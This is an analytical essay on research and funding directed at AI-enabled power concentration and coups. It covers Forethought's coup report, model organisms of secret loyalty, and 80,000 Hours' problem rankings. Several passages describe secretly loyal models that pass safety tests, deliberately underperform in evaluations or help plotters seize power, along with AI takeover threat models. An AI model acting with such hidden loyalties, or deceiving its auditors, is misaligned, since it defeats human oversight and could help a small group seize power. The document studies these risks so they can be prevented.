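One suggestion was to design AI assistants loyal to individuals. Javorsky thought an assistant should have a legal duty to serve its user's interests, as some professional advisers do, because people can't easily tell whether a company's recommendation is good for them or for the company. *AI-enabled coups* treats loyalty as a danger, because a workforce of AI systems could be loyal only to the leaders of an institution. The two positions are compatible, because power is concentrated when many AI systems all serve the same person, and assistants that each serve a different person spread it.

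The institute also said it would probably reject projects that dismissed the rapid progress of AI, only strengthened existing protections against problems such as monopolies, or would transfer power from people to AI systems. It was not looking for people who thought "democratising" AI just meant making it widely available.

Applicants had to be non-profit or academic organisations, or find one to receive the money for them. They submitted a budget, a project description of up to eight pages, and statements of at most 200 words each on their track record and the project's likely impact. Outside experts judged the proposals on relevance and expected impact. The institute did not ask applicants to estimate how likely power concentration was or how much their project would reduce that likelihood.

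The Future of Life Institute wrote afterwards that its initial goal was to understand who was working on power concentration and how. An open call is an easy way to find out, since people with relevant plans identify themselves, but it doesn't give an exact picture of who was already working on the problem. Javorsky hoped the money would also attract people with a tool from a related field who had never considered the problem, so some applicants may have started working on it only because of the call.

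### The projects

The institute published summaries of nine of the 13 projects. The table sorts these nine by the kind of power they mainly address. The categories overlap, since a company could help a government weaken a democracy.

| Recipient or project | Planned work | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined | A prototype that lets data owners charge for each query | Company power |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, information control and military systems | Company power |
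| CalMatters and The Markup | Investigations into who controls AI, with data on lobbying and campaign contributions | Company power |
| Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI | A framework for weighing national security in antitrust decisions | Company power |
| Center for AI Safety | A call for research on safeguards for open-weight models | Company power |
| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | A risk index of AI and autocracy | Democratic erosion |
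| Mila | Simulations that test defences against AI manipulation of public debate | Democratic erosion |
| Review of AI-enabled mass surveillance | A study of laws, programmes and emergency powers | Democratic erosion |
| Formation Research | Forecasts of when power structures could become permanent | Lasting control by any route |

OpenMined proposed a system in which news organisations and research institutions keep their content on their own servers and receive a payment each time an AI system consults it. AI companies need other people's data. These organisations can sue the companies or block access, but they have few ways to sell access on their own terms.

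On its page *for Publishers*, OpenMined gives the example of a publisher that lets readers' bots in for free and charges financial trading bots 0.05 cents per query. At that price a million queries would earn $500, so a publisher would need far more queries, or much higher prices, to gain much bargaining power. AI companies would also have to agree to pay for content they might be able to copy elsewhere. If the system worked, it would move some money and control from AI companies to their suppliers, but it would do very little to stop someone who already had a powerful model from using it to seize a government.

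The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, planned to use its grant to run its own call for research on safeguards for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Open models can reduce dependence on a few companies, but users can remove the models' safeguards with a little extra training. Better safeguards would make it safer to release more models openly.

They would not solve cost, the other problem with open models that Javorsky described. Training a leading model already took hundreds of millions of dollars, she said, so small organisations could not compete by building their own. She also pointed out that the big technology companies had grown powerful despite open-source alternatives to many of their products. She called the idea that openness alone would solve the problem "power washing".

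The Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative planned to measure how AI enables power concentration under every type of government, including mature democracies. Keir Reid, who led the project, had previously worked there on the threat of stable totalitarianism, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A good index could show which countries are most exposed, but it would not give the probability of a power grab in any of them, and even the top-ranked country could have a very low risk.

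Formation Research came closer to producing probabilities. It planned a model to forecast the likelihood of different *lock-in* scenarios, in which power structures become fixed for a long time. The institute was therefore funding an estimate of a risk related to the one that had motivated the call. Together, the forecasting project and the risk index received $237,865, only about 4% of the $5.6 million.

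### Did an estimate prompt the call?

The timing makes it very unlikely that an estimate of human power grab risk influenced the grant programme. Davidson gave the earliest known estimate of that risk on its own, 10%, on the institute's podcast in 2025, after the call had closed. Christiano's 2023 guesses were already public, but they did not single out power grabs. Someone at the institute could have heard a private estimate earlier, though there is no evidence of this.

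*AI-enabled coups* came out in April 2025, between the final deadline and the publication of the awards. It was too late to affect what applicants had proposed by October, but it could have affected the choice between proposals if the reviewers were still deciding.

The institute cited no numerical probability in the call, but it made two forecasts in words. It wrote that AI development was "on course" to concentrate power, and that if people introduced the technology unfairly or unwisely, most or all of the centres of power would "likely" end up in a few hands. The second forecast is conditional, and the institute didn't specify whether "likely" meant 55% or 95%, or how probable it thought an unfair or unwise introduction was.

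Javorsky gave no number either when she explained why the institute was launching the call. She said that AI was improving quickly, that companies were locked in a race, and that discussions of AI risk had treated power concentration as a "side mention". She also argued that people's ability to resist would shrink as power concentrated, so they needed to start early. These are mostly arguments about urgency and neglectedness.

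Halving or doubling the estimated probability of a coup would probably not have changed the institute's decision. The institute objected to a trend it believed was already under way, and a lower chance of a coup would not have made AI companies any less dominant. It also wanted to find out who was working on the problem, which would have been worth some money even if the probability were much lower.

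The institute had also funded related work before the call. In October 2023 it gave $150,000 to the *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) for a project on collective decisions about how to govern AI. Javorsky praised the same organisation on the podcast as an example of a more decentralised approach. The 2024 programme named this existing concern and put far more money into it.

A probability estimate might have had more effect on which projects the institute funded. If its staff had believed in 2024 that an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10% likely, they might well have included coups in the list of topics.

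### How many awards addressed a coup?

Of the nine projects with summaries, five are mainly about AI companies, three about democratic erosion and one about lasting control in general. None is mainly about preventing a deliberate seizure of power.

Davidson and his co-authors later named three risk factors for coups. The awards barely address the first two, which are AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders and secret loyalties. None of the summaries mentions testing models for secret loyalties or limiting what a chief executive can tell a company's AI systems to do. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *New RFP on extreme power concentration* did include secret loyalties among its priorities.

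Some of the awards could indirectly reduce the third factor, exclusive access to AI that could help with a coup. Antitrust enforcement might keep several companies close to the frontier, and safer open models might give more people access to strong AI. Both would help only if the competing models stayed close to the best one. An open model two years behind, for example, would offer little protection against a plotter who controlled the best model.

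The antitrust project is also relevant to alliances between a government and an AI company. Officials may hesitate to break up a company they consider essential to national security, which could leave it both dominant and close to the state. The Institute for Security and Technology planned to work out when agencies should take national security into account. Its framework could make it harder to use national security as an excuse for protecting a monopoly, or easier if the framework is badly designed.

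Two other projects, the surveillance review and Formation Research, come closest to the coup scenarios. The review aimed to map the most likely routes to AI-enabled power concentration and to find weaknesses in existing systems of government. Its research on emergency powers is relevant to an executive coup, because a leader who wants to escape the courts or the legislature may start by declaring an emergency. Formation Research's founder, Alfie Lamerton, works on coups and AI-enabled totalitarianism, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. But the institute's summary of its grant to Formation Research mentions only lock-in, so the award is weak evidence that the institute was trying to prevent coups.

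## Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups and the organisations working on the risk

In April 2025, Forethought published *AI-enabled coups*, a report of about 50 pages by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The Future of Life Institute had not mentioned such coups in its call.

### How Forethought began

Davidson, the philosopher Will MacAskill, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar cofounded Forethought in mid-2024. According to its launch announcement, it began as a collection of Google documents, then became a seminar series and finally an organisation. It took over what remained of the legal and administrative structure of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill had founded in 2018, according to EA Forum's *forethought foundation*. The founders regard the new group as a separate project.

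Most of them were already well connected. MacAskill had cofounded 80,000 Hours (Forethought, *William MacAskill*), and Dalton had headed the Centre for Effective Altruism (Forethought, *Max Dalton*). Davidson had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

Davidson and Finnveden both worked on Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which wrote long reports on questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. According to the coup report's acknowledgements, they did most of the research for it while Open Philanthropy employed them, but the views in it are not Open Philanthropy's. One of the largest funders of AI safety therefore paid for much of the work through salaries rather than a grant. Open Philanthropy is also the funder most likely to have heard Davidson's 10% estimate in private, if any funder did.

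Forethought's first money came from two wealthy donors it did not name. Their donations were enough to fund it until about March 2026, and it wanted another $1–2 million. It later raised $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions, according to *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, its funding application on the grant platform Manifund. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving had evaluated the group and recommended it to other donors.

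Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher with a grantmaking budget on Manifund, explained in a comment there why he supported Forethought, which he had invited to apply. He wrote that Open Philanthropy could not fund it directly, for reasons he considered unimportant, and that he doubted large donors would fill the gap. He had not read much of Forethought's work, but people he respected thought well of it, its coup research seemed to have had some influence, and he had found no better use for the money. He gave no probability of a coup, and his reasons didn't depend much on one.

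Forethought's *about us* page lists 14 staff, including nine researchers, among them Davidson and Hadshar but not Finnveden. Stefan Torges, who heads strategic initiatives, spends his time on measures against AI-enabled coups, according to Forethought's *Donate* page. These measures include policy proposals, methods of checking AI systems for secret loyalties, and better protection against tampering.

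In the launch announcement, the founders thought AI might do most AI research within two to eight years, but they did not say how likely a dictatorship was. They expected this automation to cause many problems at once, including dictatorship, new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital minds and the control of automated armies. They also tended to think that problems other than alignment were particularly neglected.

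### Why coups have needed so many people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

A coup can succeed with very few active participants. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups still depended on wide cooperation, because the rest of the army had to stand aside. Soldiers may do this because they fear bloodshed, think the coup has already succeeded, or don't know what is happening until it is too late. In mature democracies, most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so few people attempt coups.

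Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could remove both obstacles. Robots could supply the few battalions that a plotter needs, and false messages or hacked communications could persuade everyone else that resistance was pointless. Afterwards, AI systems could run the ministries and factories, which would make strikes and mass resignations much less effective. The new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped.

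A coup of this kind requires much better AI than existed in April 2025. "AI-Enabled Coups" assumes systems that beat the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It says such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but doesn't commit to a date.

They also estimate how many such systems one company could run. By 2030, the largest AI company might have the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. With the chips doing useful work 40% of the time, that makes roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the number of copies is:

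10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million, or 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an average American worker. The copies would therefore match between 5 million and 50 billion people. The world has about 20 million full-time equivalent workers in research and development, so a single company could have the equivalent of anywhere from a quarter of that workforce to 2,500 times as much. The authors favour the upper end. The lower end would still give one chief executive control of an enormous staff, but it would make sudden military supremacy much less certain.

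### Three risk factors

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to whoever runs an institution, even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers also want ethical limits, but the managers reply that these would hurt productivity. The finished system will later help to plant a secret loyalty if asked, because doing so is unethical but legal.

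The military version is harder to prevent. A commander-in-chief has a legitimate claim to obedience, and during a crisis there may be little time to argue about exceptions. In another scenario, an army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has clearly specified which takes precedence when the two conflict. Still, George Washington and most later American presidents chose not to seek a third term, which Forethought's report mentions as a reason to hope that some leaders will accept limits on their own power.

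Secret loyalties, the second risk factor, were hard to create when the report came out. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but their deception was crude and easy to discover. Installing a secret loyalty in a leading model also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. This protection disappears if AI systems replace those colleagues. A chief executive could then order the systems to make the next generation of AI loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next.

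*AI-Enabled Coups* distinguishes a secret loyalty from an ordinary backdoor, which makes a model behave abnormally in response to a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests flexibly, even in situations the master had not foreseen. It might pass every safety test because it understood that passing was useful.

Whether auditors would catch a hidden objective in a model depends partly on what the company lets them see. In an experiment that the report cites, researchers planted one and asked other teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The company controls this access, and its executives are the people most likely to be hiding something.

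The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. One or two companies could pull ahead of the rest, or a company's leaders could stop sharing its best systems with staff. At the time, the cost of developing a leading model was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold a year. Smaller groups could therefore match a leading model a year or two later but could not afford to build the next one.

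The evidence on competition was mixed. Only four groups developed the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than 20 did afterwards. The report still argued that the field would probably narrow, mainly because automating AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research was fully automated. A company with a four-month lead might then be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model released about three years earlier.

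Inside a company, employees use powerful models because they need them for their work. Once AI does that work, an executive could restrict access for security reasons while keeping a version without safeguards for himself. He might also be able to hide how capable it is, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests.

The three factors can reinforce one another. An openly loyal AI workforce can build secret loyalties into its successors, and exclusive access makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. But each factor could also arise alone, so preventing only one would not be enough.

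### From a risk factor to a coup

The report describes four ways to use military AI in a coup, and also how AI could assist traditional coups. The table pairs each route with some of the countermeasures the report proposes for it.

| Route | How it would work | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command | Military AI obeys one leader even when the order is illegal | Let nobody command enough systems for a coup alone |
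| Secret loyalty | Systems pass the army's tests, then obey someone outside the chain of command | Audit models and buy from several independent developers |
| Hacking | A plotter with far better tools disables some military systems and seizes others | Use the best tools to secure critical systems before wider release |
| Secret build-up | AI systems design and manufacture weapons without human workers | Oversee weapons research and any factory that could quickly switch to weapons |
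| Familiar coups and democratic backsliding | AI helps a leader win elections, watch opponents and exploit legal loopholes | Ban partisan use of government AI and share strategic tools widely |

Unlike the first three routes, a secret build-up does not require the armed forces to have deployed autonomous systems widely, though not everywhere. In the report's example, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones and uses the drones to neutralise key officials.

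An AI-enabled coup of the familiar kind might not need robots. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a few of them could hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. They could then take the main government buildings while the rest of the army did nothing. Plotters in earlier coups used rumours and captured radio stations for the same purpose.

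Davidson and his co-authors left out some other routes, including one in which a company earns enough to buy most of a country's resources and becomes the government in practice, all without breaking a law. That would be extreme power concentration but not a human power grab. An organisation that worked only on the report's countermeasures might do little to prevent it.

### What the authors would do about it

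The countermeasures in Forethought's report fall into three groups: rules for how people may use AI, technical methods of enforcing those rules, and arrangements that keep power spread among several institutions. The report recommends that AI companies put the rules in their contracts with governments and in *model specs*, documents that describe how a model should behave. One such rule is that a model should refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system.

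Rules are of little use if an executive can train a model to ignore them, so the technical proposals include dividing the stages of development among different teams, having several people review the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected. A test team would then try to defeat these safeguards under realistic conditions.

Buying from several companies offers less protection if they all rely on the same AI. If five contractors used one company's AI to design drones for a defence ministry, a loyalty or security flaw in that AI could end up in every drone. The report recommends that the underlying AI come from different developers too.

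The most contentious advice in *AI-Enabled Coups* is to avoid a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Such a project could reduce dangerous competition and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models, but it would also leave nobody outside the project with enough expertise to check it. A member of Forethought's team, replying to a comment on its launch announcement, wrote that the more one worries about gradual disempowerment, the more valuable a single project might be, for instance one run by several countries. He was quite unsure about this and less worried about gradual disempowerment than Davidson. If he is right, avoiding a single project to prevent a coup could make gradual disempowerment more likely.

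A leader who wants to seize power could first remove many of the safeguards against a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives three reasons why safeguards could still help. Some, such as the terms of a government contract, can't be changed without the other party's consent. Many leaders might never think of seizing power unless an easy opportunity appeared. And nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to stage a coup, so even powerful people have reason to support protections against one.

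The last reply is the least convincing. The head of a leading AI company already knows he is much more likely than most people to end up in that position. The first two are stronger, particularly for someone who is tempted but hasn't yet made a plan. They are a reason to install the safeguards before anyone knows how to get round them.

### As important as AI takeover?

In the forum post introducing the report, Davidson claimed that the risk is "comparable in importance" to AI takeover but much more neglected. The report does not make this comparison. It concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups should be a top priority for anyone committed to democracy and freedom.

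Davidson supported the comparison with two short, parallel arguments. Both begin with people developing superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned, seeks power and seizes it for itself. In a coup, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for the group. He did not give a probability for any step.

The similarity of the arguments is a good reason to take both seriously, because someone who believes that AI could defeat a country's army and police on its own behalf can't easily deny that it could do so on a person's orders. But this mainly shows that a coup is possible. How likely one is depends on the middle step, where the arguments differ slightly. The AI in the first argument wants power, while the second includes no claim about whether anyone in the group that controls the AI wants to rule the country.

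Both arguments depend on superhuman AI arriving, so the chance that it arrives doesn't affect which risk is larger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that it does arrive, with a 20% chance that it is misaligned and seeks power and a 50% chance that a small group controls it. Suppose too that an attempt by either the AI or a group is equally likely to succeed. If one in ten such groups would attempt a coup, the chance of a coup attempt is 5%, a quarter of the chance that the AI seeks power. If half of them would, the chance is 25%, and a successful coup is more likely than a successful AI takeover.

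In a footnote, *AI-Enabled Coups* makes "no claims about the prevalence of actors who would seek to seize power", but it argues that the threat is worth reducing despite the uncertainty. It adds that the most plausible plotters begin by wanting much less than that. Davidson came closer to an estimate four months later on the AXRP podcast, where he gave a rough 40% chance that someone at the top of an AI company would do something egregious before checks were in place.

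The report describes the likelihood in words, calling the risk "alarmingly high" and saying countermeasures could reduce it to "very low levels". These phrases could mean 30% and 1%, or 5% and 0.1%. The report does give a number for AI progress, Davidson's 40% estimate for a sudden jump in AI capability. Forethought evidently trusted its model of AI progress more than any model of political ambition.

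The importance of coup risk also depends on how bad a coup would be, which *AI-Enabled Coups* discusses at greater length than how likely one is. A ruler who no longer needed human supporters could commit atrocities that they would have refused to carry out. If the coup happened in the country with the best AI, he might dominate the rest of the world, and AI systems could preserve his goals after his death. Someone who accepts all this might consider coups and AI takeover comparably important even while thinking coups several times less likely.

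The claim that the risk is neglected has better support. Forethought explains that most research has focused on misalignment partly because earlier thinkers made a detailed case for it, whereas hardly anyone had done the same for coups. 80,000 Hours' count of a few dozen people working on the risk is consistent with this. The risk will become less neglected as more people work on it, even if a coup remains just as likely.

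Serhat, a commenter on Manifund, challenged Forethought's evidence, asking what established the relative likelihood of the threats in its report and how anyone would test whether the safeguards work. The first question has no good answer because there is no record of AI-enabled coups. Researchers can make some progress on the second by building a secretly loyal model and trying to detect its hidden loyalty.

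### Formation Research

Alfie Lamerton founded Formation Research to do work of this kind, though secret loyalties were not his first topic. He started at about the same time as Forethought, and in September 2024 he received £4,000 from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses. *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, his appeal for a year's funding, describes Formation Research as a one-person organisation that might hire one more researcher.

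His original subject was lock-in of any kind, not only of power structures. His two main examples were a dictator who uses AI to live longer and run worldwide surveillance, and an AI system in permanent control. He argued that lock-in might affect everyone for trillions of years, that no other organisation was working on it, and that there were concrete ways to reduce it.

Lamerton did not cite a probability, but he hoped to publish one by the end of the year. He planned to use forecasting methods and statistical models to estimate the chance of lock-in by a given date. He wanted the British government to use the resulting tests on leading AI models. The Future of Life Institute later supported the forecasting with its $80,300 grant.

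In a post about its choice of project, Formation Research says that the coup report and Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours led it to switch to secret loyalties. Lamerton had been looking for a problem that was important, tractable, neglected and suited to him. After the interview, he wrote a proposal to apply the sleeper-agent methods to secret loyalties, then planned a six-week pilot.

He also contacted Forethought, whose staff were looking for someone to do technical work on secret loyalties. They introduced him to the researcher Fabien Roger, who joined after the pilot. A few months later, with help from Roger and Davidson, Lamerton's project produced what he describes as the first *model organisms* of secret loyalty. Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, as biologists study a disease in mice.

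Such experiments can show how easily a loyalty survives further training or which tests reveal it, but not how often a chief executive would want to plant one. The auditors also tend to have an easier task in these experiments, since a loyalty may be much easier to detect in a model built by a small team than in one built by a company's entire AI workforce.

The post gives three reasons for the choice, none with an estimate: secret loyalties could help a small group seize power, there is plenty of concrete work to do, and very few people are doing it. The organisation expected to continue for another six to twelve months before deciding whether to audit models for companies and governments, build tools for other auditors or add a second subject. It was still recruiting a founding team, so it was very small.

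### EuroSafeAI and the Institute for Law & AI

EuroSafeAI, a non-profit association near Zurich, is the only one of the three new organisations that may have started after the coup report. OnlineInfo.ch's *EuroSafeAI* (2026), an extract of Swiss register data, lists three board members and describes its officers as unpaid. One board member, Zhijing Jin, is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and leads the organisation. She has been on the board since 2026, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Jin Zhijing* (2026). Swiss associations can exist before they register, so the group may be somewhat older.

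The Jinesis Lab, an existing group, hosted EuroSafeAI's opening, and 72 people attended, according to Jinesis Lab's *EuroSafeAI Launch Event*. The research listed in EuroSafeAI's *Democracy Defense* includes a 2024 conference paper in which AI agents played villagers who shared a limited resource, and most models used it up.

Other projects, closer to politics, test whether AI models repeat false versions of 500 disputed historical events and whether they prefer democratic or authoritarian leaders. The models generally favoured democratic values, but were more favourable to authoritarian figures when the researchers wrote in Mandarin. This could matter if officials come to rely on AI for advice. It doesn't show whether a model would help a president dissolve parliament, which is closer to what *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that companies test.

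EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety for Democracy* gives a different reason for the organisation's existence: as AI systems interact in markets, supply chains and critical services, the results become hard to predict or control. It also mentions systems that act against their developers' intentions, whereas an AI-enabled coup would usually depend on systems that do what someone intends. People at EuroSafeAI have also called for more technical work on power concentration because so few people do it, though they are unsure how large the risk is.

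| New organisation | Start | Size | Known funding | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Mid-2024 | 14 staff | $5.2 million in 12 months | AI may advance very fast, and problems other than alignment are neglected |
| Formation Research | 2024 | One person at first | £4,000 from BlueDot Impact and $80,300 from the Future of Life Institute | Lock-in, later secret loyalties, as an important, tractable and neglected problem |
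| EuroSafeAI | Board records from 2026 | Three unpaid board members | No published total | Interacting AI systems may be unpredictable, and AI may threaten democracy |

The Institute for Law & AI belongs in a separate category because it existed before the coup report and works on many legal questions. It was a partner in the Future of Life Institute's antitrust project. It also works on *law-following AI*, meaning systems that refuse illegal orders. This work is relevant to coups because one of the coup report's main recommendations is that AI should obey the law even when a head of state tells it not to. There are also good reasons to want law-following AI that don't involve coups, such as ensuring that a company's AI accountant refuses to commit fraud.

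Training AI systems to follow the law leaves some gaps as a defence against coups. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. A system that follows the letter of the law could act on a loophole that no human officer would take seriously, and a leader could use AI to search for one. Training every system to defer to a court would avoid some of these disputes, but it could also allow the judges to stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend testing models on a vast number of strange cases before anyone gives them weapons.

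None of the founders cites an estimate of human power grab risk as a reason for starting an organisation. Davidson later made one, but Forethought was already about a year old when he gave his 10% figure on podcasts in 2025. Lamerton's project also began before Davidson gave that figure. He switched to secret loyalties after a report that gave no probability and personal contact with its authors. He could have heard Davidson's figure in one of their conversations, but he doesn't mention it in his own explanation.

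Forethought has since tried to bring in more people directly. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, open until 1 February 2026, offered seed funding, advice and help setting up new projects. Forethought wanted people who knew about subjects such as national security, AI auditing or democratic decline, and who were willing to consider very advanced AI. Applicants didn't need a definite plan or an opinion on how likely a coup was.

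## The 80,000 Hours ranking and its career advice

80,000 Hours has ranked extreme power concentration second on its list of the world's most pressing problems since at least January 2026. In 2024 it ranked a similar problem, stable totalitarianism, much lower and used a probability estimate to explain why. It gave no overall probability in any of the articles in which it moved extreme power concentration up the list. It sends readers who want to work against extreme power concentration to Forethought's expression-of-interest form.

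### Stable totalitarianism

*Stable totalitarianism* is rule by a regime that demands complete obedience from everyone it rules and lasts for many millennia or forever. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Hilton (2022) knew of nobody working on the problem full-time. He drew on an essay by the economist Bryan Caplan, who estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours thought the risk was much lower but gave no figure of its own, and rated the problem "sometimes recommended".

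Caplan's 5% estimate depended heavily on the number of independent countries. He put the risk at 0.1% if that number did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He therefore worried that fear of pandemics or climate change would push governments to unite. 80,000 Hours took this concern seriously, but thought those dangers might well require more international cooperation.

Stephen Clare wrote a much longer version of the profile in 2024. Totalitarian regimes have so far ended through war, resistance at home or the death of a leader, and he argued that AI could help a dictator with all three. It could supply better weapons and surveillance, and an AI system could go on pursuing the dictator's goals after his death. 80,000 Hours estimated the risk over roughly the next century from three guesses:

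- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible
- a 25% chance that a leader or group then tries to achieve it
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

Multiplying the three guesses gives 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. Doubling all three would raise the result eightfold, to 2.5%. Caplan's 5% estimate covers ten centuries, which comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly, so the two estimates are closer than 0.3% and 5% suggest.

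Clare's first published figure was much lower. *David Althaus's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, notes that Clare's article put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thought such a regime was considerably more likely than that to control a substantial part of humanity's future, with a chance of perhaps more than 1%. Clare had argued that other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s.

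When 80,000 Hours posted the article on the EA Forum that October, under the title *Stable totalitarianism*, it said it had already made changes in response to feedback. The estimate was now 1 in 330, about 90 times the earlier figure. This is a rare case of an organisation in this field raising its published estimate, although part of the increase may come from a broader definition. The later version counts a regime that permanently controls one large country, while Althaus described the earlier figure as the chance of a regime controlling the world.

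Despite the higher estimate, 80,000 Hours did not make stable totalitarianism a top priority. It still called the problem an "emerging challenge", its term for a problem that might be extremely pressing but whose nature and solutions are unclear, and kept the rating at "sometimes recommended". It wrote that stable totalitarianism might not be among the most important problems only because it seemed less likely than other catastrophes. In *Why Orwell would hate AI*, an August 2024 newsletter from 80,000 Hours, Clare put the chance at "much less than 1%" but considered the problem worrying enough for the list.

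In this case, a small probability clearly did keep a problem low in the ranking. A 90-fold increase in the estimate made no visible difference to the problem's rank because even the higher figure was small compared with the risks that 80,000 Hours assigned to its top problems.

### Near the top, without a number

In April 2025, the same month as the coup report, 80,000 Hours published a short profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, and acknowledged in a footnote that it was largely based on that report. The profile covers power grabs by AI companies, military leaders and politicians. It lists five countermeasures, including requiring several independent authorisations before military AI takes extreme action.

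Like the report, the profile gives no probability of a human power grab. It also has almost no career advice. Readers who wanted more could listen to an interview with Davidson or read a general article on careers in AI governance.

Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* put AI-enabled power grabs near the top. The organisation had ranked "risks from artificial intelligence" first since 2016, but its profile of that problem was mainly about AI systems with goals of their own. The update separated power grabs from that entry and merged several categories of problem into one ranking. The update followed an April decision to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn to do a wide range of tasks as humans can.

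The new profile replaced stable totalitarianism on the list. 80,000 Hours wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most likely to be severe and urgent, and to include dangerous concentrations of power that fell short of totalitarianism.

80,000 Hours wrote that it was "not sure how likely or severe" power grabs could be, but it thought that because so few people worked on them, they might be even more important for readers to consider than AI takeover. It cautioned that the problem might look less pressing as more people studied it, and that it might add little danger if people dealt adequately with the other problems on the list.

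Neglect alone can't explain the high ranking, because in 2024 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working solely on stable totalitarianism and still ranked that problem well below the top. By 2025, the organisation must also have judged the problem larger or more solvable, or changed how it compared problems.

The broader definition accounts for at least some of this. Using AI to seize a country counts as a power grab even if the regime collapses after 20 years, whereas stable totalitarianism has to last. If Clare's third guess were 50% instead of 5%, because success no longer required permanent rule, the total would rise from 0.3% to about 3% without any new evidence about dictators or AI. 80,000 Hours didn't publish a calculation like this, so it is only a plausible reconstruction.

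### Hadshar's full profile

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, wrote the full profile of extreme power concentration. In its topic archive, 80,000 Hours dates the profile to October 2025 and treats it as an update of the April article, although it covers much more than power grabs. Hadshar announced it on the EA Forum in December. She added two other routes to extreme power concentration, which can work together with a power grab or with each other.

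One route to a power grab is economic. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so whoever controlled the AI that replaced those workers could become enormously rich. In an extreme case, one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world combined. 80,000 Hours lists demanding conditions for this: the country or company would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading.

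The other route is *epistemic interference*, in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. For example, AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, or progress might be too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Hadshar wrote in the forum post *New 80k problem profile* that epistemic interference might have an early point of no return, because a society that can no longer understand events will probably fail to stop the other routes too. She had found surprisingly little research on it.

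In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how the routes might combine in the United States. In her scenario, elections continue, but the parties increasingly choose their candidates with biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. This would require better AI than exists today, though not a robot army. Hadshar said that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry only about moderate concentrations of power.

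Davidson's 10% can't be used as an estimate of this wider risk, because a coup in one country and extreme power concentration can each happen without the other. But Hadshar almost certainly knew his number, since he had given it publicly by August 2025, they were colleagues, and she thanked him for helping with the profile. She could have given an estimate for her own definition or explained how his related to it. She did neither, so the number is probably missing more because of a choice about what to publish than because no estimates were available.

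The profile describes the likelihood in words, calling some of the mechanisms behind the risk "decently likely" and the probability of extreme concentration "high enough to be very concerning" but far from a certainty. To support "decently likely", Hadshar cites a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. It put the chance of full automation of human labour at about 20% before 2050 and 50% by 2116. The median respondent also saw a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI.

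These forecasts cover whether the technology will arrive. They don't cover whether anyone would use it to take control, or whether courts, voters and rival companies would stop them. A reader could accept every figure in the survey and still put the risk of extreme power concentration at 1% or 30%.

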